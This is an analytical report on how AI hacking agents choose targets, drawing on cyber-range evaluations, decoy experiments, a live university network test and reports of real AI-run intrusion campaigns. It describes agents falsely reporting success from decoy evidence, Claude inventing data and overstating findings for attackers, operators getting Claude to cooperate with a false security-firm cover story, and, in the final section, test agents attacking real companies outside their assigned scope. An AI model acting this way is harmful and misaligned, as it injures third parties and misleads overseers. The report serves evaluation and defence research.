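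Wrong rejections add up over a route, as failed break-ins do. An agent that wrongly rejects 19% of genuine hosts would accept all three genuine hosts on a route only 53% of the time, if its errors were independent.

False reports of success need to be measured separately because an agent can direct relatively few actions at decoys and still base its reports on what it finds there. Against the responsive decoys built by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 directed 38% of its actions at decoys, the lowest share of the four models tested, but 96.5% of its claims to have completed the task rested on decoy evidence, the highest share. Together, the four models directed 50% of their actions at decoys, and 648 of their 724 claims (89.5%) rested on decoy evidence. An operator who trusts such a claim may stop looking for the real target. Agents have also made false claims of success in real campaigns.

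The researchers then ran GPT-5.4 in Cordeiro and colleagues' scaffold, which looks for signs of deception. The agent spent 40% of its effort on decoys, about as much as before, but the share of its claims that relied on decoy evidence fell to 78%.

Checking an agent's reports is more reliable than asking whether it has noticed a decoy. In five runs, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine while labelling something else in the same report as a decoy. Scoring also has to separate what an agent sees from what it claims. Roh and colleagues found a planted secret in ARTEX's output in 55 runs. They counted only 30 of these as false reports, excluding 18 in which the secret appeared only in a tool's raw output and seven in which ARTEX expressed doubt about it.

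## Whole-network ranges and live networks

Some evaluators test a whole intrusion, from the first scan to the final goal, in a cyber range with dozens of hosts or on a real network with thousands. The evaluators always pick the target organisation and usually set the goal. The agent picks which hosts and weaknesses to attack, but most evaluators score only how far it gets.

### AISI's ranges

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with four subnets and about 20 hosts. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so it averaged about 18 in the seven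 that failed. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten.

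The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. Two agents that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the ranges as hosts, services and vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". The agent starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it. It has to find the hosts and work out which weakness leads to the next host, but it doesn't choose the victim or the goal. The builders deliberately made these two networks vulnerable, included no active defenders and set no penalty for triggering an alarm, so an agent that attacks the wrong host loses only time and tokens.

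AISI plots completed steps against tokens used, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. An agent that often picks the wrong host would need more tokens to reach a given step, but so would one that picks the right host and is slow to break in. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that one can't tell from such a record whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning over a long task.

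AISI's designers wanted the ranges to test more exploration than capture-the-flag tasks do. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a 2025 talk, Ghanem explained that every machine in a typical capture-the-flag task is visible to every other, so a quick scan reveals the whole environment. Such tasks also contain few convincing false leads, whereas an attacker in a company network may chain several weaknesses together and still make no progress. Ghanem wanted agents to have to backtrack and to use what they learned in one part of a network in another, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of a distant subnet. But the attacker started with initial access, so the ranges did not test the search for a way in from the internet.

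*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, as a hardened enterprise network with no planted attack path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. The successful models found routes that AISI had not intentionally placed.

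This is better evidence of choosing well inside a network than a completed run of The Last Ones, because nobody had arranged for each step to lead to the next. It also weakens the implicit hint that a task must be solvable. But the models still didn't have to choose an organisation. Target choice is also harder to score when a range has no planned route, because the evaluator has no list of correct decisions to compare with the agent's.

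### Dead ends in MHBench

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) introduced MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. The agent has to steal particular data in ten networks and gain full control of key hosts in the other 30. Each network has between two and 48 of these targets, which the paper counts as critical assets. The agent receives the goal and some basic details, such as the range of addresses visible from outside, and has to discover the rest.

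The networks contain paths that do not lead to the target. In one run on a network modelled on the Equifax breach, the agent broke into a web server that gave it no further access. It then tried a second web server, found login details there, and used them to reach the databases.

Singer and colleagues first tested existing systems on ten of the networks. The best was ExpertPromptShell, in which a language model issues commands directly, following a prompt the researchers wrote with a security expert. They compared its logs with a reference solution for each network and classed 47% to 90% of its commands as irrelevant, depending on the model and network. For example, it tried to exploit services that had no usable flaw or searched for badly configured files.

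This is one of the few attempts to measure wasted effort in a whole-network test, but it relies on hindsight, because a command counts as relevant only if the attack required it. An agent that doesn't know the route has to examine some secure services to learn that they are secure, so even an excellent attacker would issue some commands that count as irrelevant. To identify poor choices, the researchers would need to assess each choice by what the agent knew at the time.

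Their own system, Incalmo, takes over part of the work. The language model picks from five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another host, and ordinary programs carry them out. The model can also consult a record of what it has found and a service that suggests possible routes. Both Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with five attempts of up to 75 minutes per network:

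| Result | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where it gained at least one critical asset in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Networks where it gained at least one in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| Networks where it gained every critical asset over the five attempts | 9 | 0 |

All three measures count what the agent gained, and none scores its choice of targets. An experiment that switched off parts of Incalmo comes closer to measuring that choice. When models could no longer consult the record or the route service, they each succeeded in one to five fewer of the ten networks. When they had to pick from 19 detailed actions instead of the five broad tasks, all ten models tested failed in all ten networks. Help with carrying out an attack therefore seems to have mattered more than help with choosing a route. But the two are hard to separate, because a list of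 five tasks also leaves the model with fewer decisions, and the programs that carried out the tasks continued to use the route service.

Incalmo's failures on the remaining three networks came from poor reconnaissance. The agent had to scan once from outside and again from inside, but Singer and colleagues concluded that it did not understand that scans from different positions can give different results. On other networks, it sometimes stopped after gaining one asset, although the route service could have shown it more. When using the smaller model Claude Haiku 3.5, it once infected all 15 outward-facing web servers twice and lost 35 minutes.

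### Ranges with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* includes tests on eight MHBench networks with up to 30 hosts. Claude Opus 4.6 had an hour for each network and captured 67 of 164 flags. In the 30-host network, it broke into all ten web servers and then all ten employees' computers, but it captured only 20 of 30 flags because it never discovered the service that led to the ten databases. Choosing between the web servers was not difficult, because all ten had the same flaw.

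The researchers then added defenders that also ran on language models. In a network with two web servers and four databases, a defender on one web server didn't stop the attacker from entering through the other, which had the same flaw, and capturing four of the six flags. In the 30-host network, a defender on a database made no difference, because the attacker never got that far. (The published results credit this defender with protecting 33% of the flags, but the attacker had missed the same number with no defender present.)

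When defenders covered every host, the attacker captured nothing in either network. In the larger one, the defenders stopped it by making every server unreachable, which in a real company would also lock out staff and customers. The attacker had no other target to choose, so this result doesn't show how it would respond to a partly protected network.

The researchers also used a 15-machine training lab from Hack The Box. They withheld from the agent the hint that the company supplies for each flag. Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags. In another run it captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the 19 as legitimate.

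In professional exercises from the company CYBER RANGES, the researchers counted the hosts that the agent fully controlled. Like counting flags, this rewards an agent for attacking everything within reach, whereas a spy who wants the contents of one server would avoid doing so.

### Scoring decisions separately

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* comes closest to measuring choice separately. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, bases the scenarios on real incidents and represents each as an attack tree, a diagram that branches from the attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it and shows the conditions each step requires. The full scenarios contain several possible paths. An agent may have to work out which stolen passwords open which hosts, or whether to move to another machine or learn more about the one it already controls. Some of the necessary information is in unusual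 places, such as recordings of meetings.

Irregular lists "branching-decision accuracy" among the abilities it assesses. It records wrong turns and plans that lead to dead ends as separate kinds of failure, a distinction that outcome grading hides. (Irregular scores whole scenarios with a system called SOLVE+, described in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.)

The company keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training, and its description of the benchmark contains no scores. The method also depends on how complete each tree is. Agents in ExploitGym often found a more useful flaw than the one they had been given. If an agent finds a good route that is missing from the tree, a grader would have to recognise it, or the agent could look as if it had made a mistake.

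### A live university network

Before their experiment with hints, Lin and colleagues compared ARTEMIS and other agents with human professionals on a real network, where nobody had planted the weaknesses. The network belonged to a large university's computer science department and had about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets, seven of them public and five accessible only through a private connection. The researchers did not add or remove any hosts. The university checked for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on patching, so most hosts were probably hard to break into.

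Ten professional testers and the agents received the address ranges and an account with a student's permissions. They chose which hosts and services to examine, but not which organisation to attack or what data to steal. The testers could do up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used several models.

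| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Severity score | Complexity score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester in first place | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Human tester in third place | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Human tester in fourth place | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
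| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, but agents made far more errors than people did. People submitted 71 findings, of which 69 (97%) were valid, while ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 15 (68%) were valid. Each side submitted one duplicate, and the other invalid findings were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a device when the device had sent it back to the login page.

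The scoring system makes the ranking a poor guide to target choice. Penetration testers normally go for the easiest serious flaws first, as an attacker would. Lin and colleagues deliberately departed from this practice by giving extra points for technically complex findings. If they had scored severity alone, the winner and the fourth-placed tester would have swapped places, and ARTEMIS would still have come second.

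An agent that can pursue many leads at once has less need to rank them well. When a scan revealed something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started another agent to investigate it, with up to eight running at once. The human testers had to put some targets aside. One noted that a directory server was "less interesting but still worth investigating later" and never returned to it, while ARTEMIS investigated a similar server straight away and found a flaw.

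The best human testers were more likely to explore further after finding a flaw, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one type of remote-control device, ARTEMIS reported minor configuration errors but missed a flaw that gave control of a Windows machine. Eight of the ten human testers found that flaw. ARTEMIS also had trouble with the device's graphical interface, so its priorities only partly explain its poor result there. However, its text-based tools helped it break into an old server-management system that the human testers had given up on because their browsers wouldn't open it.

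The instructions may explain some of these differences. Lin and colleagues advised the human testers to prioritise serious vulnerabilities and judge what was worth their time, but told the agents to find and exploit every vulnerability they could. An agent that reports a minor flaw and moves on to the next host is roughly following its instructions.

The winner had also done a lot of reconnaissance on the public part of the network before receiving the machine for the test. This probably saved time later, though the study can't show how much it added to the score.

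Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the network contained, so nobody can calculate what share of them each participant found. The ten testers found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two testers, which suggests that many more remained undiscovered. The researchers could have used their logs to calculate how many of the hosts each participant investigated were vulnerable, but they didn't report this. They also note that the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked.

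The live network revealed a large difference between agents that had performed similarly on single-target tasks. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the Cybench tasks and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 with the same model, and CyAgent came last with 19.4. CyAgent stopped in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, and both reported mostly flaws that a scan could reveal. ARTEMIS therefore did better partly because it searched for longer.

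### Staying within the permitted targets

On a live network, an agent can also choose a target that it has no permission to attack. A member of Lin and colleagues' team watched every agent session, ready to stop it, and saw no agent or person leave the permitted scope. But AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people.

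In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in a simulated network. They divided 40 people into 20 pairs matched by experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other had no language model. All had eight hours to test the same network, in which only one subnet was visible from outside.

The researchers counted the hosts on which each person found something and, separately, each person's actions against systems outside the permitted scope. People with the model made more valid findings and covered more hosts, but their out-of-scope actions also increased sharply. Scoring only findings would have missed that increase. The out-of-scope count covers only whether a target was allowed, so it would not detect an agent that spent all eight hours on worthless hosts within the scope.

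In one run without a person, the same model failed to get a foothold on any internal host. The researchers chose it partly because it rarely refused such work. It is weaker than the best models, so the result doesn't show what those models could do alone.

### From a small range to a large network

An agent that completes a range must have discovered everything its route required. Results on The Last Ones give a rough idea of how reliable this discovery was. An agent that completes 32 steps in a row in 30% of attempts must pass each step about 96% of the time on average (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). It can't complete a step without finding what the step requires, so it must find it at least that often on average. Even with this average, discovery could have failed often at one or two steps.

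An agent can try every host in a small network, just as it can try every service on a TermiBench host, so it can succeed without choosing well. If it divides 100 million tokens equally among 20 hosts, each gets five million, twice what AISI allows for a whole task in its main set of narrow tests. With 8,000 hosts, each would get 12,500. One command in Singer and colleagues' tests returned more than 30,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens, so a single careless command could use up most of a host's share. On a network that large, the agent would have to rule out most hosts with scans that use few tokens and then choose carefully among the rest.

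A range with many vulnerable hosts also makes an agent's judgement look better than it would in a mostly secure network. Suppose an agent correctly suspects 90% of vulnerable hosts and wrongly suspects 10% of secure ones. In an invented range and an invented large network, it would perform as follows:

| | Range | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 20 | 8,000 |
| Vulnerable hosts | 15 | 80 |
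| Vulnerable hosts it suspects | 13.5 | 72 |
| Secure hosts it suspects | 0.5 | 792 |
| Share of its suspects that are vulnerable | 96% | 8% |

The agent is equally good at telling vulnerable hosts from others in both networks. In the range, almost any suspect is worth attacking. In the large network, an agent that attacks its suspects in random order needs about 12 attempts to reach the first vulnerable one. That may be acceptable to an intruder who just wants a foothold and doesn't mind being noticed. An intruder who wants one particular host among the 864 suspects would need more than 400 attempts on average.

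Incalmo allows the only direct comparison among these exercises. It succeeded in 37 of MHBench's 40 networks, but when Lin and colleagues ran it on the university network, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blame Incalmo's rigid plan of tasks. They also ran it with GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues could not test because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. The size of the network may therefore not have caused the failure. To isolate the effect of size, an evaluator could take a range that an agent already completes, add hundreds of patched hosts, and run the same agent again with the same budget.

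## What reports of real AI-run campaigns show about who chose the targets

Evaluators always name the organisation to attack, so their tests can't show how an AI agent would pick a victim. Reports of real intrusions offer some evidence about who makes that choice. In the best-documented campaign, people chose the victims and approved the most important steps, while the AI made most of the smaller choices inside each network.

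### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The fullest account of such an intrusion is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it.

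The attackers built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. Most of the tools were open-source programs that penetration testers use. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

A campaign began when a person entered a target. The operators then had to get Claude to cooperate, so they said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Once this worked, the framework started reconnaissance on several organisations at once.

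Claude did this reconnaissance with almost no guidance. It listed each organisation's systems, studied how they checked users' identities, and looked for weaknesses. In at least one network that the group broke into, it also mapped the internal services and picked out the valuable ones, including databases and the platforms that ran the company's automated workflows. (Agents in cyber ranges have also found valuable hosts, though not reliably.)

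When Claude found a promising weakness, it wrote an exploit, tested it and reported the results. A person then decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Claude had already selected the weakness by then, so the person was accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

After the break-in, Claude collected login details, worked out which services they opened, and used them to move through the network. Anthropic calls this "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure". Anthropic describes the human role in two ways. In one passage, people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In another, they reviewed the credentials, but Claude needed their approval only to access particularly sensitive systems, which would have left it much freer to choose hosts.

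Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. At one technology company, it searched databases, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. People approved the final selection. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, adds that Claude prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal, but a person directed the final download.

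Throughout the campaign, Claude kept records that let operators resume work after a break or hand it to colleagues. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term operations.

| Decision | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations to attack | Little or nothing | Entered the targets |
| Which systems and weaknesses to examine | Searched for them and assessed them | Gave the initial instructions |
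| Whether to break in | Recommended a weakness and prepared the exploit | Approved the attack |
| Which internal hosts to enter | Matched stolen credentials to services and moved between hosts | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access, at least to the most sensitive systems |
| Which data to take | Searched the data and ranked it by value | Approved the selection and directed the final download |
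| What to do with the access later | Kept records of the intrusion | Apparently passed access to other teams |

How much control the approvals gave people depends on how often they refused the AI's recommendations, and Anthropic does not give the number of refusals. An operator who rejects half the recommendations is using the AI as an assistant, but accepting every one leaves the choice to the AI.

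### What the account leaves open

GTG-1002's operators chose the victims, but this doesn't show that Claude couldn't have done so. Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to have it propose targets. A state-sponsored group has reasons to make that decision itself, since its sponsor has particular intelligence needs and may want to avoid a diplomatic incident. The cover story was probably another reason, because a real penetration tester already has a client, and asking Claude which company to attack would have made the story less believable.

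It is also unclear how good Claude's choices inside the networks were. Anthropic reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The same weakness led agents in the decoy experiments to report planted secrets as genuine. Claude may also have exaggerated the importance of some of the "high-value" systems. Anthropic doesn't say how many valuable systems it missed or how many worthless ones it recommended.

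Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a "handful" of roughly 30 targets, which adds to the doubt. If a handful means five or six, at least four in five attacks had no confirmed success, though some may have succeeded without Anthropic finding out. The company doesn't explain the failures. Claude may have pursued the wrong weaknesses, or the targets may have had good defences.

Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the testing company Irregular, points out that attackers can spread their work across several AI providers, so that each sees only part of it. If GTG-1002 had used another company's model to choose its victims, Anthropic would have seen a person enter the names and could easily have concluded that a person had chosen them. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out from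 its records.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, but argues that the case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. That is plausible, because the framework relied on common tools and could have worked with another model, but the evidence about this particular group is still missing.

Outsiders have little evidence to check the account against. Anthropic named none of the victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. It did publish such traces for several of the cases in its September 2026 report. MITRE's catalogue entry for the campaign follows Anthropic's description closely, so it isn't independent confirmation. MITRE is also slightly more cautious about who was responsible. It describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", whereas Fortune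 (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" in state sponsorship.

Irregular accepts Anthropic's main claims, including that people set the objectives. Its main qualification is that checking Claude's false claims slowed the campaign and remained a practical barrier to fully autonomous attacks. Irregular sells simulations of such attacks to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

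### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had reported on a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and demanded money not to release it. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic*, the organisations included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

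Claude seems to have had more say in decisions about data in this case than in the espionage campaign. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying the criminal let Claude make "both tactical and strategic decisions". Claude decided which data to take and how to put psychological pressure on the victims, and it analysed their financial records to set the ransoms. In the espionage campaign, GTG-1002's operators kept the final decision about data.

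These decisions all concern what to do with a victim, not whom to attack. The criminal seems to have taken whatever opportunities came up, since a hospital and a church have little in common as targets for extortion. Anthropic later wrote that the intrusions started from compromised VPNs (private connections into an organisation's network). If the criminal attacked wherever such a connection was available, nobody may have chosen the victims individually.

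Anthropic's descriptions of the human role are hard to reconcile. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic said people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations" in that case, in contrast to the later GTG-1002. Both descriptions can be true if a person decided on each step and Claude carried it out, but then "end-to-end" describes how much of the work Claude did and is little evidence of how much it decided.

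### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Few of the attackers Anthropic caught in the following months gave the AI as much freedom as GTG-1002 did. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 (6.5%) had used the AI for lateral movement, where it might have chosen the next host. Most used it for preparation, such as writing malware. These figures cover only attackers Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so they may not represent attackers in general.

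Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers now ran groups of agents against many victims for hours or days with little supervision, but Anthropic concluded that people were still "heavily involved in target selection".

Human control was clearest in GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine or military drones. A person made each targeting decision, though AI helped gather public information for lists of people to deceive with fake messages. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. As in the attack on the web design firm that served British energy companies, somebody had to recognise that a supplier of no interest in itself could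 provide access to the intended targets.

A criminal group called GTG-50014, whose members Anthropic suspects are affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion collective, often picked its victims based on which credentials it had stolen. One member built an automated system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Most of the confirmed breaches linked to that member began with credentials found by this system or by a similar search of software developers' accounts. The member chose where to search, but the owners of any working keys became potential victims, even if the group had never heard of them.

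Another member broke into a software provider and used the provider's access to take data from about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. A single decision to attack the provider exposed all of these customers, so the number of victims is a poor guide to the number of targeting decisions.

In Anthropic's report, the case that came closest to an AI choosing victims was a reconnaissance system run by GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly 50 organisations. People gave the system a set of industries to start from, either directly or through written instructions. It searched for exposed systems in those industries and compared possible entry points with known flaws. It then stored what it found, which "expanded the target set for the next sweep".

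This doesn't show that the AI decided whom to attack. It may have added every related address it found to the list of candidates, without judging which were worthwhile. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether people approved the additions. People did make a further selection later, when they concentrated their own hands-on work on victims in China even though the AI was searching around the world.

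GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, chose its targets by industry. After succeeding against one AI vendor, it repeated the method against about 30 AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which it never obtained. An operator kept a file for each target that defined what the agents should attack, much like the scope of a penetration test.

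### Reports from other organisations

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, makes the strongest claim of autonomy. Google believes that the attackers used a system its researchers named "exploit_agent" with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the system monitors widely used software for security updates, works out what flaw each update repairs, writes an exploit and runs it.

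This system evidently chose which flaws to exploit, or at least took them as the updates appeared. It is less clear who chose the victims, and Otto doesn't report it. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. If the system had attacked everyone who ran the flawed software, the victims would probably have been spread more widely, so a person may have restricted it to France. But the server may have held data from only part of the campaign.

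Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an agent that ranked weaknesses to attack. It first searched for newly published demonstrations of attacks on 10 families of products and ranked the weaknesses by how exposed the products were. It then moved on to seven weaknesses that it rated as more valuable. The choice of weakness largely determines the victims of an untargeted attack, so the agent made much of the decision about whom to attack, although it chose products and not organisations. The campaign had little impact, so it is weak evidence that the agent chose well.

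An AI agent that carries out an attack by itself may not have chosen the victim. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent designed to run a full attack without human help. An Israeli firm reported another such attack, on Taiwan's government, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. The firm suspects hackers linked to China. Taiwan's government would be an obvious target for them, so the AI probably didn't choose it by itself.

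The number of agents also doesn't show who chose the targets, because a person can give any number of agents a list of names or let a single agent attack whatever it finds. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a campaign with 44 agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

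### Whether human target choice is a bottleneck

If people can choose targets quickly, leaving this choice out of evaluations might hardly matter. An attacker would name the victim, just as the evaluator does, and the AI would do the time-consuming part. The timings from GTG-1002 seem to support this view. Anthropic gives two examples, from which it is possible to estimate the human share of the time and how many intrusions one person could supervise at once:

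| Stage | AI work | Human review | Human share of total time | Intrusions one person could supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From first scan to exploring the network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% | 25–31 |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% | 19–25 |

(The estimates pair the shortest AI time with the shortest review and the longest with the longest. They assume that the AI waits during each review and that the person does nothing else.)

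However, the reviews in both examples took place after the victim had become a target. They concerned whether to exploit a weakness and which data to take, not which organisation to attack. Analysts could have spent weeks on the list of 30 organisations before anyone entered the first name into the framework. Anthropic also estimates that people did 10% to 20% of the total work, which is more than these reviews would account for. Choosing targets, building the framework and checking Claude's false claims may each explain some of the difference. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because effort and time are different measures.

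The timings do show how human approval could limit the size of a campaign. One person could keep roughly 20 to 30 intrusions going at once, but further agents would have to wait for a decision. For 1,000 victims, the two reviews together would take about 120 to 500 hours. A large intelligence agency could find the staff for that, but a lone criminal would have to attack fewer organisations, approve recommendations without reading them, or let the AI decide.

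Attackers can also choose victims in groups, so a large number of victims doesn't by itself make human choice a bottleneck. GTG-50020 decided to attack AI companies, and GTG-50014 followed whatever credentials it found. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Nobody needs to consider each victim individually in an attack like this.

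Choosing takes more work when each victim needs separate judgement. GTG-2002 had at least 17 potential victims, and the criminal had Claude work out which data would be most damaging to each one and how much it could pay. This would have taken one person a long time. In such a case, a test may leave out little by naming the organisation, but if it also names the file to steal, it leaves out a decision that real attackers have used AI to make.

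The attacker's own skill also affects how much the AI decides. Anthropic observed that the people behind data thefts often didn't understand the networks they were attacking and left the details to the AI. An expert who spends two minutes reviewing a recommendation may notice that it leads to an unimportant server, but a beginner can do little in that time except agree, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the AI's choice.

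The time people spend is a poor measure of what their choices contribute. An experienced spy may need only ten seconds to name the right government department, but only because the spy already knows which department handles the matter of interest. To test whether an AI could replace that knowledge, an evaluator has to withhold the department's name and see which department the AI picks.

Choosing targets carefully also matters less when attacks are cheap. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of attacks without changing what they can earn, so victims that were once unprofitable become profitable. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, for an average return of $1,000. A criminal who must spend $5,000 on each attempt has to find better targets, but one who spends $50 can attack every such firm. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over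 100 company websites* (2026) reports that some successful intrusions cost about $50 each in a campaign against more than 1,200 websites. That figure comes from a trade news site and covers only some of the successes, so the average cost per break-in was probably higher.

When attacks take little effort, choosing targets carefully beforehand may therefore matter less, and sorting the results may matter more. A criminal with access to 100 companies still has to decide which ones deserve further work, what data to look for in each, and whether the AI's reports of success are true. GTG-50014's members tested stolen credentials in bulk and graded them for resale. Spies have less to gain from indiscriminate attacks because they want information from a particular organisation.

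The objection is thus strongest where a skilled group already knows which organisation it wants to attack, because a test that names the organisation then leaves out little of what the AI would have to do. The objection is much weaker for the choice of hosts and data, which even GTG-1002's operators largely left to Claude, and for attackers who can't judge the AI's recommendations. An evaluator could measure how much human approval adds by running the same agent in a cyber range with an expert reviewing its recommendations, with a beginner reviewing them, and with automatic approval. If the agent did as well with automatic approval as with the expert, attackers could drop the reviews and run as many intrusions as they could pay for.

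## Tests in which agents attacked systems outside the exercise

In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without being asked to. Evaluators had given them fictional targets, but the agents could reach the internet, and most looked elsewhere when they couldn't get at the assigned target. These accidents are rare evidence of how an agent chooses a victim that no person has named, but they are few and uncontrolled, and evaluators noticed them only because something had gone wrong.

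### Anthropic's review

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents spread over six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

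All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

| Model | Assigned target | What it attacked instead | Why it did so | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A fictional company's chat application | A real company with a nearly identical name | It took the name, and the fact that it could reach the site, as signs that the site belonged to the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
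| Claude Mythos 5 | A fictional company's systems | Whoever installed a malicious package it had published, then a security company | It expected the fictional company to install the package | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | A machine that shut down automatically during the run | A company at a nearby network address | It took neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets | It recognised a real company and stopped |
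| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A machine that it had accidentally made unreachable | Another organisation's machine | It assumed that the machine belonged to the exercise | It used up its token budget |

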